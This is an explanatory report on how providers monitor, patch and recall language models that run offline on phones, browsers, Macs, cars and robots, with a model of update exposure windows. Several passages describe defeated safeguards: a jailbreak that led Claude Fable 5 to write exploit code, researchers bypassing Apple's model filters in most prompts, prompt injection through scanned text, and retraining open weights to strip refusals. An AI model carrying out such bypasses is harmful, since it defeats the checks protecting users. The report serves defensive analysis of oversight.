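# Keeping safety behavior current in language models that run offline on devices

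## What changes when a language model runs on the user's device

An on-device language model runs on the user's own hardware, such as a phone, laptop, car, or robot. Whether or not the device has a network connection, the user's text and the model's answer need not pass through the provider, the company that trained the model or ships it in a product. Most people are more familiar with hosted models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These run on the provider's servers, and users reach them over the internet.

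Where a language model runs matters for safety because people keep finding flaws in models after release. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can watch for failures, quickly change the model's behavior for everybody, or switch it off. Once copies are on millions of devices, the provider needs another way to do each of these things, and for some copies there is none.

### Weights, safety training and filters

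A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, the provider starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. To run it, software loads the weights into memory and combines them with a numerical encoding of the user's text, producing the answer one fragment at a time. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can technically do this without the provider's permission.

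A language model that runs on a device has to fit on it. Apple ships an on-device model with 3 billion weights (also called parameters). Such a model takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it is a large part of why phones can run language models. Apple's bigger on-device model has 20 billion weights, too many for a phone's or laptop's working memory, so the full set stays in flash storage and only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time.

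A model trained only to predict text will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. Safety training is further training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and take care with sensitive ones. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so changing it means changing the weights or adding to them.

A filter is a separate check, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that reads the main model's input or output and blocks unsafe text. Because it is separate, the provider can replace it without changing the main model, and anyone who controls the machine can leave it out.

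Products combine these layers. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three of them in Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android phones. Google gives the base model safety training. For particular apps, it then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behavior, and includes safety examples for that app in the adapter's training. Filters check both the prompt and the result before the app receives anything. Safety behavior is whatever the model and its filters together refuse, block, warn about or handle with care.

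### Where on-device models run

Gemini Nano comes with high-end phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp, according to ケータイ Watch's *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026). Google said in its *Gemma 4* announcement that Gemini Nano reached over 140 million devices. Google's Chrome browser can also download a copy to desktop computers. macOS 27 brought a language model to every Mac that supports Apple Intelligence, and Simon (2026) notes in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that any script on the machine can call it with a two-word command.

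On-device models are coming to cars next. Volkswagen Group's *Auto China 2026* (2026) announced an assistant for the company's new Chinese models, due in the second half of 2026, with a language model that runs entirely in the vehicle. Mercedes-Benz has targeted the same period for a first embedded speech system in North America, built with the model developer Liquid AI.

Many people also choose their own model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and quite a few of these models are small enough to run on a phone. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* compares models that fit in 8 gigabytes after quantization, with speed measurements from an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra.

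### What users gain

Privacy is the most obvious gain, and it can be much firmer than a promise in a privacy policy. AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, has no direct internet access, handles each app's requests separately and, Zhang and Couque write, keeps no record of inputs or outputs. Somebody who asks such a model about an illness or a violent partner leaves no transcript on a company's server for an employee to read or a court to demand. (The app that passed the question along may still keep its own copy.)

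A local model also works on a plane, in a basement or during an outage, and it answers without the delay of a round trip to a data center. Reddi's *Generative AI at the Edge* gives the example of an endoscope that summarizes its findings for the surgeon during a procedure. A local model suits this case because patient data should not leave the device and the operating room may have no internet.

Independence from the provider probably deserves more attention than it gets. A person who has the weights can keep using the model even if the provider raises its prices, goes bankrupt or changes its policies. A researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and a government cannot cut off access by sending an order to one company.

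These gains limit how on-device models can be kept safe. A scheme that uploaded everyone's conversations, or stopped the model from answering without a fresh connection, would remove most of the reason for running the model locally.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The events of June 2026 show how much control a provider has over a hosted model, and how that control can harm people who rely on the model. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

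On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) traced the order to the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips.

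The trigger was a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that much weaker ones could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that now blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

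If people had been able to download the weights on 9 June, foreign nationals would already have had the file by the evening of the 12th. Anthropic could have closed its download page, but it could not have stopped any existing copy from running. The staged return would also have been impossible, because Anthropic could not have locked everyone out before letting approved organizations back in.

The repair would also have worked poorly if Fable 5 had run on users' devices. Anthropic could still have trained and published the classifier, but each user would have had to install it, and the people whose requests it exists to block are the least likely to do so. Handing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 requires a server between the user and the model, as does the monitoring that the whole strategy relies on. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)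 explains that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. It would not have had this data if the weights had been on users' machines.

Some of the work doesn't require control over anyone's copy of the model. Anthropic could have reproduced Amazon's finding, compared it with other models and warned the public just as well without that control.

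A provider that controls an update channel can still send a new filter or a shutdown command to models on users' devices, and each device receives it when it next connects. Running the model on devices changes the exposure window, which is the time from the discovery of a flaw until a given device runs the fix. A fix to a hosted service reaches all users at once, but devices receive it at different times, and some may never receive it.

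The June 2026 recall may also show a drawback of central control. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over it. If that account is right, a great many people lost a working tool for more than two weeks for very little benefit. Users of a downloaded model would not have been affected. This is a serious argument for local copies, but it depends on the fact that no one can withdraw them, even when they are dangerous.

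### Why safety behavior goes out of date

The weights on a device don't change over time, but the model's safety behavior can still become inadequate because its developers fitted it to the attacks, uses and rules they knew about at the time.

New attacks are the most familiar reason that safety behavior goes out of date. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that attacks on models succeeded less often during 2025, but skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The improvement came from better training methods, but models that had already shipped don't benefit from them. A hosted service that watches for abuse would probably stop an attacker before ten attempts, while an attacker with a private copy can make ten thousand without being monitored.

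The uses of a model also change. Google's early developer documentation recommended Gemini Nano for narrow jobs: rephrasing, suggesting replies, proofreading, and summarizing. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* gives developers a sample prompt that has the model decide whether a comment breaks a forum's rules. A wrong decision there can silence someone, which is worse than wasting a reader's time with a poor summary. Although that sample came with a new model, a developer can just as easily write a new prompt for an old one, and safety examples gathered for summaries will not have covered the new use.

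The same goes for anything that apps connect to the model. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* describes a framework that lets apps give the on-device model tools, such as text recognition and barcode readers, and swap tools and instructions mid-session. When a model reads a scanned letter from a stranger, the text may contain hidden instructions, which is called prompt injection. Testing before release cannot cover tools that are written afterward.

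Understanding of harm also changes. *AI Safety Report 2026* (heise online, 2026) relays initial findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output despite contradictions. If these findings hold up, training a model to avoid forbidden topics does not address the problem, because it arises in ordinary answers.

Finally, the law can change while a model stays the same. Fable 5 was the same model on the evening of 12 June as on 11 June, but fewer people could lawfully use it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told AI developers to evaluate whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. A device that shipped without such a control can get one only through an update.

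Outdated safety behavior can also be too strict. For example, Anthropic's new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, and the company plans to refine it. A device that received only the first version would keep blocking its owner's legitimate work.

### Four tasks and three kinds of deployment

Keeping a released model safe involves four tasks, all of which occurred in some form in June 2026: oversight, incident monitoring, patching and recall. Oversight means knowing which versions of a model and its filters are in use, testing how they behave, and having someone with the authority to act on the results. Government researchers did part of this when they tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Incident monitoring means learning about failures in actual use and working out what they have in common; makers of medical devices call the organized form post-market surveillance. Patching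 means correcting copies that have already shipped, as the new classifier did. Recall means correcting, disabling or taking back a product that is already in users' hands. A company sometimes carries out a recall by issuing a patch, but it can also switch the product off, as happened with Fable 5 for some weeks.

How hard these tasks are depends mostly on the link between provider and device. A model is vendor-updated if its provider controls a working update channel. One example is Gemini Nano on a regularly connected Android phone, where AICore distributes and updates the model without any work from app developers. Google can patch such a model, but learning what has gone wrong is harder because AICore keeps no record of requests.

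A seldom-connected model runs in a product that rarely or never goes online, so updates arrive late or not at all. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* is built for robots that must work without a network. It turns text instructions, camera images and readings of the robot's posture into movements, so a failure can cause a collision. In its July 2026 model card, Google DeepMind recommends surrounding the model with separate motion controllers and hardware safety mechanisms, which keep working whether or not an update arrives. Only selected testers have the model for now. A car with a built-in model could belong in either group, depending on how often it connects and whether its maker still sends updates.

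The third kind is the user-held copy, an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs with software of their choice. OpenAI directs users of its gpt-oss models to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and names Ollama and llama.cpp among the programs that run them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* concedes that after release, determined attackers could retrain the models to get around refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Even well-meaning developers may have to rebuild the safeguards in OpenAI's hosted products.

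Models built on the same base can be deployed in different ways. Google publishes Gemma 4 as an open-weight model, uses it as the base for Gemini Nano 4, and built its robot model on the Gemma family. A flaw in a shared Gemma base could affect all three. Google could send a fix to phones running Gemini Nano 4, and robots would get it the next time someone connected them. For people who had downloaded Gemma, Google could only publish a corrected version and hope they switched to it.

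## Chrome's built-in model: automatic updates and the choice to refuse them

Google has documented almost every step of how it updates Gemini Nano in desktop Chrome, so the model is a good first case of a vendor-updated model. Chrome uses it to warn about scams, help people write, summarize pages and organize tabs. Websites can also use it through the built-in AI APIs. Google can replace the model on every computer that has it without the owner doing anything. Many users learned this in May 2026, and some objected.

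### From download to deletion

According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the first download normally starts when a web page calls a function that needs the model, such as `Summarizer.create()`. Chrome then runs a shader, a small graphics program, to estimate the speed of the computer's graphics processor. Fast machines get a larger variant of Gemini Nano (for example, 4 billion weights), and slower ones get a smaller variant (perhaps 2 billion). Chrome can also run the model on the main processor, which requires at least 16 GB of memory and four cores according to Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026). If a machine fails all these tests, Chrome doesn't download a model.

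The installed model takes up about 4 GB, but Chrome won't start the download without roughly 20 GB of free space and an unmetered connection, as Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) reported in August. Closing the tab doesn't stop the download. If the user closes the whole browser, the download resumes if they reopen Chrome within 30 days.

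Chrome looks for a new base model each time the browser starts, and for new adapters and other supplementary files once a day. While a new base model downloads in the background, the old one keeps answering. Chrome then swaps the two without any downtime, and the next request from a web page goes to the new model. (A prompt that is running at the moment of the swap may fail.)

Every update is a complete copy of the model. Google says that weights can differ greatly between versions, so computing and applying only the differences could be slow. Correcting a single unwanted behavior in the base model therefore requires downloading the whole model again. At 20 megabits per second, a 4 GB download takes about 27 minutes.

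These rules affect the exposure window. Someone who always closes the laptop lid instead of quitting Chrome could go weeks without a check for a new base model, though a new adapter would arrive within about a day. Updates must meet the same requirements as the first download, except that Chrome skips the disk-space check if a model is already on the device. If those requirements include an unmetered connection, someone who only gets online through a phone's data plan may never receive a fix.

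Chrome deletes the model when free disk space falls below a threshold or when an employer's policy disables the feature. It also deletes the model if the user has not met other eligibility criteria for 30 days, which may include use of the APIs. Deletion can happen at any time, even while the model is answering. Chrome doesn't download the model again until an application requests it. Google describes these deletions as housekeeping and doesn't mention recalls, but Chrome could presumably withdraw a dangerous model the same way.

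### Why a new base model needs new adapters

Some of Chrome's functions, such as its proofreader, combine the base model with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Google can release a new adapter for an existing base model, but because of how LoRA works, a new base model always requires a new set of adapters.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For example, a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096). Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, and the adapted model computes with the sum *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as *W*, so adapters are small downloads.

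Training adjusts *A* and *B* so that *BA* works well when added to this particular *W*. If Google replaces *W* with a new matrix *W′*, the sum *W′* + *BA* gives a model that nobody has trained or tested. It may work passably if *W′* is close to *W*, or it may produce nonsense. If *W′* has a different shape from *W*, the addition isn't possible. For the same reason, the larger and smaller variants of Gemini Nano can't share an adapter.

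This makes adapters less useful for repairing safety behavior. A provider could deliver a correction quickly in an adapter, but would have to retrain and retest it for each new base model that still had the flaw.

### A laptop that stays offline for three months

Suppose somebody takes a laptop with Gemini Nano already installed to a research station that has no internet. The model keeps working, but each time Chrome starts, its check for updates fails. Nothing in Google's documented process makes the model stop, or warns the user, because the model has become old. (Some firmware systems use expiry dates for this, along with protection against rollback.)

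How long the model then stays depends on how much the owner uses it. If a browser extension or an offline web app calls it every few days, it probably stays for the full three months. If nothing calls it, Chrome may delete it after 30 days, and the adapters would be deleted about 30 days later. The rule works as a crude expiry date, but it removes unused copies and keeps the ones in regular use, where outdated safety behavior matters more.

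When the laptop is back online, Chrome finds the new version the next time the browser starts, and it keeps using the old one until the download finishes. Until then, a model three months out of date is again reading text from the live web. If someone discovered a flaw on the owner's first day away, the laptop is exposed for three months plus the wait for a restart and a download. Most of that time was probably fairly safe, since hostile websites couldn't reach the laptop. The riskiest part is the short period after reconnection, which Google could shorten by having Chrome check for a new model as soon as the connection returns.

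If Chrome has deleted the model from a laptop that then comes back online, it downloads the latest version the next time a page tries to use the model, which is less convenient for the owner but safer.

### What users and developers can learn about an update

A web page cannot detect which version of the model Chrome has installed. Users can find the version number by typing `chrome://on-device-internals` into the address bar, but the number doesn't show what Google changed.

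A forum's website might use Gemini Nano to check comments before they appear. If the model accepts a comment about suicide one week and rejects the same comment from somebody else the next, the forum's developer can't tell whether Google updated the model, whether the second person's computer has the smaller variant, or whether the model's answers vary a little between runs. The developer could test a fixed set of comments every week, but this would only show how the model behaves on the developer's own computer.

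*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) studies this kind of problem. Hatherley had earlier defined update opacity as the inability of experts who inspect a model to explain, in general, why its output for the same input differs from a previous version's. Read strictly, the definition would cover nearly every language model update, because even the engineers who trained the model can seldom explain in general why billions of changed weights produce a different answer. The 2026 paper sets the more achievable standard that users should understand enough about a change to recognize it, tell others about it and act on it sensibly.

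Users can fall short of this standard because nobody recorded the relevant information, they can't access it, or it is too technical or too long to help them. Google presumably tests each version of Gemini Nano before releasing it, so in Chrome's case the main obstacle is probably access. Hatherley's definition covers cases such as a doctor not knowing why a medical AI system's output changed. Chrome's problem is more basic, because a web developer may not even know that Google replaced the model.

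Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change only when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. Announcing every change would not help much, since people would stop reading the announcements. Their worked example comes from medicine, but the idea would suit Chrome. Google could run each version on the same harmful and harmless requests, publish how often the model refuses each kind, and alert developers when a rate changes by more than a set amount. One objection is that a precise description of a fix would help attackers who target computers that don't have it yet. Google could withhold the details until most computers have updated.

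On Android phones, AICore updates Gemini Nano automatically, much as Chrome updates its built-in model. Zhang and Couque explain that AICore's downloads pass through a separate open-source app called Private Compute Services. Outsiders can therefore inspect the code that fetches a new model, but they can't learn from it how the model's behavior has changed.

Microsoft's counterpart is Phi Silica, a small language model for Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI processor. According to Microsoft's support notes from 2025, Phi Silica is a Windows component that Windows Update downloads and installs automatically, with separate packages for different makes of processor. Each release has its own support article and appears in the computer's update history, so a user who notices a change in the model's behavior can check whether an update arrived around that time. The articles contain little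 beyond a statement that the component has improved.

### The dispute of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on his blog, That Privacy Guy. Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated audit of websites. Nobody used the keyboard or mouse in that profile, and Chrome never asked permission to install the model. The Mac's log of file changes showed that Chrome created a folder for the model on 24 April and moved a 4 GB file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome also installed several smaller models, which Hanff identifies as models for text safety and for routing prompts.

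The audit loaded websites, which can trigger the download, so the log alone doesn't prove that Chrome acted unprompted. But Hanff also found a setting for background downloads switched on in the profile, and later reporting supports the view that Chrome started the download itself. In June, Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* described proposed code that would make Chrome wait for signs that a person uses AI features before downloading the model. According to the article, the existing code downloaded the model to every eligible computer and would remain available even if Google adopted the change. However, Google told Ars Technica, in a passage quoted in the TidBITS thread *Chrome browser installs 4GB AI model w/o consent?*, that several factors decide whether a machine gets the model, including its hardware, account features and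 whether the user has visited a site that calls the model.

Hanff's main legal argument is based on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Chrome works without the model, and the owner of an untouched profile had not requested any AI feature. Hanff also estimated that sending one copy to 500 million computers would emit about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That total is a guess because Google doesn't publish how many computers receive the model. Each full update would add a similar amount.

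Google replied on 6 May with a statement that Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reproduces. The company said that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powers scam detection "without sending your data to the cloud". It also said that in February it had begun rolling out a setting to turn off and remove the model. Hanff had missed this setting, as had others, because not everybody had it. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* reports that the setting appeared on a Windows machine but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome.

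Hanff answered that an off switch wasn't enough because the law requires people to opt in, and that the setting had appeared only after the model was on the disk. The evidence for the second point is weaker, because his records show that one rollout controlled both the download and the setting but don't establish which came first. Still, people have little chance to refuse a download when the off switch arrives at about the same time and they are told about neither.

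The two sides also disagreed about whether the file comes back after a user deletes it. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users’ devices?* (2026) called that claim unverified, but Engadget's reporter had deleted the folder and seen the file return within minutes. By August, Google warned on its help page that deleting the files by hand would not prevent future downloads.

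### What the off switch offers

Turning off Chrome's "On-device AI" setting deletes the model and stops Chrome from downloading it again. Features that depend on the model stop working. Turning the setting back on lets Chrome download the model again. Lauren Weinstein, who runs the Privacy Forum mailing list, turned off the AI features on a new Mac and apparently freed about 4 GB immediately.

The setting thus combines two decisions that people might want to make separately: whether to have the model and whether to accept changes to it. Google documents no way to keep a version that works well and decline the next one, so users must in effect choose between a current model and none.

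A current model is the latest one Google offers for that computer, which can still be many months old. The version that reached Hanff's computer in April 2026 was numbered 2025.8.8.1141. The first part appears to be a date, and if so, Chrome had given a brand-new profile a model from the previous August. Even with the setting on, the offline laptop ran an old model for three months.

"None" also may not cover every AI feature in Chrome. According to Google's support page, quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, some AI features don't rely on the local model and may still run after its removal. Hanff notes that the prominent "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends what people type to Google's servers. Someone who removes the local model for privacy and then uses that button instead ends up with less privacy.

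Chrome does not let users freeze the model at a version of their choice, and for safety this is mostly an advantage. If they could, some would stay on old versions for years, and a few would pick one because its refusals were weak. The restriction hurts people with a good reason to keep a version, such as developers whose applications worked better before the last update. They would do better with an open-weight model.

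### Security and consent

The security case for automatic updates is strong. People put off updates that they have to install themselves, and a published fix tells attackers what to try on everyone who hasn't installed it. Chrome's model is also easy to reach. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* warns that once the model is installed, any site with a standard encrypted connection can run it, with no consent prompt and no limit on how often. A flaw in an old version would be open to every such site that its owner visits. (A European law on product security will make automatic updates the default for many products.)

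An automatic update can also make a model refuse harmful requests less reliably or start blocking harmless ones, and the faulty version would reach every computer that checks for updates. Users have no documented way to return to the previous version, and developers may not know that the model changed. These risks are a good reason to test updates and release them gradually, but not to make each user approve them, because few people could judge from a dialog box whether the new weights are safer than the old ones.

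Hanff's complaint is mainly about the first installation. He proposes that Chrome ask before the first download or wait until somebody uses an AI feature, list the model files in its settings, and leave the model off once a user deletes it. Google could do all of this and still update every installed copy automatically. Read literally, Hanff's legal argument might also cover updates, since each one stores another 4 GB on the device. But once a person has asked for an AI feature, Google can much more easily argue that keeping the feature's model safe is a necessary part of the service.

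The argument for asking users before downloading the model is weakest for scam detection, which protects people in the background. Those most likely to fall for a scam may also be likely to dismiss a question about a 4 GB download, so some of them would lose the protection if Google had to ask. TechRadar noted that the exact benefits of the AI version over the non-AI version aren't clear, so we don't know how much protection they would lose. Google could make a much stronger case for not asking by publishing how many scams the local model catches that the older method misses.

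## Apple's on-device model: how long a reported flaw took to fix

Apple's on-device model is part of the operating system, so a new model reaches an iPhone or Mac only when the owner installs a system update. Chrome, by contrast, can download a new model without changing the rest of the browser. In October 2025, researchers told Apple they could get past the model's safeguards, and Apple released a fix about five months later, in March 2026. Because these dates are public, outsiders can estimate how long the flaw left people exposed.

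### A model inside the system

Apps send text to the model and get text back through the Foundation Models framework, a set of functions that Apple provides. RSAC, the company that runs the RSA security conference, describes its tests of the model in *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* As far as its researchers could determine, neither users nor apps can read the weights directly. Apple can therefore put checks around the model that apps can't leave out, which isn't possible with a downloaded open-weight model.

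Apple has published little about these checks, but the researchers inferred a likely sequence, which 9to5Mac describes. An input filter checks the app's request and makes the call fail if it finds unsafe content. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and an output filter either lets it through or makes the call fail.

Simon later found signs of a similar design in macOS 27 by watching which files the system read and what it logged. A separate safety process loads two models with 300 million weights each. Judging by their names, one classifies requests and the other checks images. Simon also found a reference in the log to a list of forbidden output fragments, and points out that Apple could update these safety models without changing the main one. At 4 bits per weight, the pair would take up about 300 megabytes.

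RSAC tested the 2025 generation of Apple's model. The 2026 generation, which Apple built with Google, includes two on-device models, AFM 3 Core and the larger AFM 3 Core Advanced. The larger model needs Apple's most capable hardware, so two iPhones with the same version of iOS can run different models. Apple may have to develop and test a safety fix for each. Apple also uses separate guardrail models for different languages, so a fix that works in English may still need work in Thai.

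Apple's graders preferred the new Core model's answers on 45.6 percent of text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3 percent. Apple says its models have also made significant progress on safety, but its announcement includes no safety figures.

### What a system update changes for apps

According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a change log for developers, the model changes when a user updates to version 26.4 of the operating system and again with version 27. Both times, Apple tells developers to test their prompts on the new model. The sample code in Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* uses one prompt for versions 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4. Apple apparently kept the same main model from the release of iOS 26 in September 2025 until March 2026.

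Developers have to record the old model's answers before they lose access to it, compare them with the new model's, and keep a separate prompt for each version if the difference matters. Unlike a website that uses Chrome's model, an app can check the version and choose its prompt to match.

Apps that relied on adapters had a harder time. Under iOS 26, developers could train their own LoRA adapters for Apple's model, each about 160 megabytes. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple told them to train one for every version of its toolkit, because each version matched particular system releases. The last toolkit doesn't work with version 27, and a developer who asked about a replacement in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that version. Apple had listed making the model follow a specific policy as one reason to train an adapter,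 so an app that used one for this purpose needs another method after the upgrade. Apple still uses adapters itself. Simon found one in the bundle that macOS 27 loads for apps.

System updates are also large. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has released macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) put the macOS 26.4 download at about 7.15 GB for a Mac with an Apple processor. Along with the new model, the update included eight new emoji and a compact layout for Safari's tabs. This bundling probably helps sometimes, since people who have never heard of prompt injection may update to get the emoji. But owners who delay an update because it might break a program they need for work also delay the repair of the model. Unlike Chrome, macOS lets them keep an old model, but only if they go without every other fix in the update.

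### From the report to the fix

RSAC reported the flaw through Apple's security research portal on 15 October 2025. Its researchers had bypassed both filters and the model's own guardrails and made the model produce a result of their choosing. They succeeded with 76 of 100 random prompts. The true success rate is plausibly between about 67 and 83 percent, which is high enough for a practical attack.

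RSAC published a mild example, in which the model insults the user. The researchers argue that an attacker could also manipulate any data or functions the affected app can access, such as health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editor. This is plausible, but an attacker could do much less harm through an app that only displays a summary than through one that lets the model change files.

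RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were already using apps that could expose them to the flaw. It counted reviews of the apps that Apple highlighted in September 2025 as using the model, assumed that between 0.5 and 5 percent of customers write a review, and then estimated how many downloads were recent enough to include the model. The range is wide mainly because the assumed review rate varies tenfold. Even 1 million people would be few compared with the 200 million or more capable devices that RSAC believed were in use by December 2025. However, the estimate leaves out apps that Apple hadn't highlighted and any that adopted the model later.

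Apple released iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, 160 days after the report. RSAC says these versions harden the system against the attack but gives no new success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack still sometimes works. The public write-up followed on 9 April, according to AppleInsider. RSAC had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real users. That is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model, because neither RSAC nor Apple can normally see requests to an on-device model.

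The reason the fix took 160 days isn't public. Apple could have shipped a finished fix sooner, in iOS 26.2 or 26.3. TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), which uses data from apps with the company's analytics, shows iOS 26.2 on over 67 percent of devices in February and iOS 26.3 on over 64 percent in March. Apple may have needed the time to develop and test a fix, or it may have decided to wait for the new model in 26.4. Anthropic took less than three weeks to repair Fable 5 and begin restoring it, but it had taken the model offline and was under much more pressure.

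### Estimating exposure after a fix

Once a fix is available, each device remains exposed until it installs the update. Suppose a share *q* of devices never updates, and the others update with a half-life of *h* days, meaning that half of those still waiting install the fix in each period of that length. If a device has *L* days of use left, the average exposure per device after the fix is

(1 − *q*) · *h* / ln 2 + *q* · *L*.

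The first term covers devices that eventually update. After *t* days, a fraction 2^(−*t*/*h*) of them is still waiting, where *h* is the half-life in days. Adding up that fraction over all future days gives the average wait, *h* / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the half-life. The average is longer than the half-life because a few devices wait a very long time. The second term covers devices that stay exposed until their owners stop using them.

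A first estimate assumes that 5 percent of devices never update, that the unpatched share of the rest halves every 30 days, and that devices last another 1,000 days. Devices that eventually update then add 0.95 × 30 / 0.693, or about 41 days, to the average exposure after the fix, and devices that never update add 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 days. The average is therefore about 91 days, and more than half of that comes from the 5 percent that never update. Getting willing users to update faster would reduce only the 41 days.

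The exposure window also includes the time before the fix. Adding the 160 days Apple took to release it brings the average to about 251 days, if every device was in use throughout. Shipping the same fix 100 days earlier would have helped more than getting every device to update on the day of release.

The average gives every day of exposure equal weight, but a day in May was probably riskier than a day in January. Few people knew how the attack worked until 9 April, after which anyone could read about it.

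### What the adoption figures imply

The assumed half-life of 30 days is reasonable for iOS, though perhaps a little long. Apple released iOS 26.5 on 11 May 2026 (*About the security content of iOS 26.5 and iPadOS 26.5*, 2026). TelemetryDeck found it on over 47 percent of devices by the end of May and on just under 80 percent by late July. A half-life of about 16 days fits both figures if 82 percent of devices would ever install that version. Version 26.4 spread more slowly, reaching a little over 55 percent in the first half of May, which suggests a half-life of 24 to 30 days. At that speed, only 25 to 30 percent of devices would have had the fix when the public write-up appeared.

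The share of phones that never update, *q*, is harder to estimate. According to Apple figures in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (2026), 86 percent of iPhones introduced in the last four years ran iOS 26 on 7 June 2026, 11 percent ran iOS 18, and 3 percent ran something older. The phones in that last group had gone almost 21 months without installing iOS 18, so 3 percent is a reasonable low estimate of *q* for recent phones.

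Counting everyone who didn't have iOS 26 gives a high estimate of 14 percent. This is probably too high, because many of these people update late. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) reported that 26 percent didn't have it in February.

| Assumptions (with *L* = 1,000 days) | Days from slow updaters | Days from devices that never update | Average exposure after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
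| First estimate: *q* = 5%, *h* = 30 | 41 | 50 | 91 |
| Low estimate: *q* = 3%, *h* = 16 | 22 | 30 | 52 |
| High estimate: *q* = 14%, *h* = 30 | 37 | 140 | 177 |

Devices that never update contribute the most exposure in all three cases. For the flaw that RSAC found, the low estimate is probably closer to the true figure. The Foundation Models framework arrived with iOS 26, so apps on iPhones still running iOS 18 couldn't call the model through it. The long-term exposure comes from people who installed one of versions 26.0 to 26.3 and then stopped updating, but people who installed a major new version within six months of its release are likely to keep updating.

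Older devices lag further behind. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) reports adoption of version 26 at 79 percent for all iPhones and 68 percent for all iPads on the same day in June. iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026) reports that 14 percent of all iPhones ran iOS 18 and 7 percent ran an earlier version. Many of the iPhones not on iOS 26 are too old to run Apple's current model, but as today's capable phones age, more of them will probably stop receiving updates while their models keep working.

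A fix that comes only with a major new version takes longer to spread. iOS 27 came out in the week of 14 September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features you’ll use all the time*). It was on just over 16 percent of devices at the end of September and 36 percent at the end of October (TelemetryDeck, 2026, *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026*). By 3 December it had reached 60.7 percent (TelemetryDeck data in Vaculík, 2026, *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*). Apple causes part of this delay, because it usually waits about two months before it pushes a major version to people who have automatic updates turned on (Daring Fireball, 2026, *Apple Releases iOS 26 Adoption Rates*). Waiting gives Apple time to find bugs in the new system, but it should not have to delay a model fix for the same reason.

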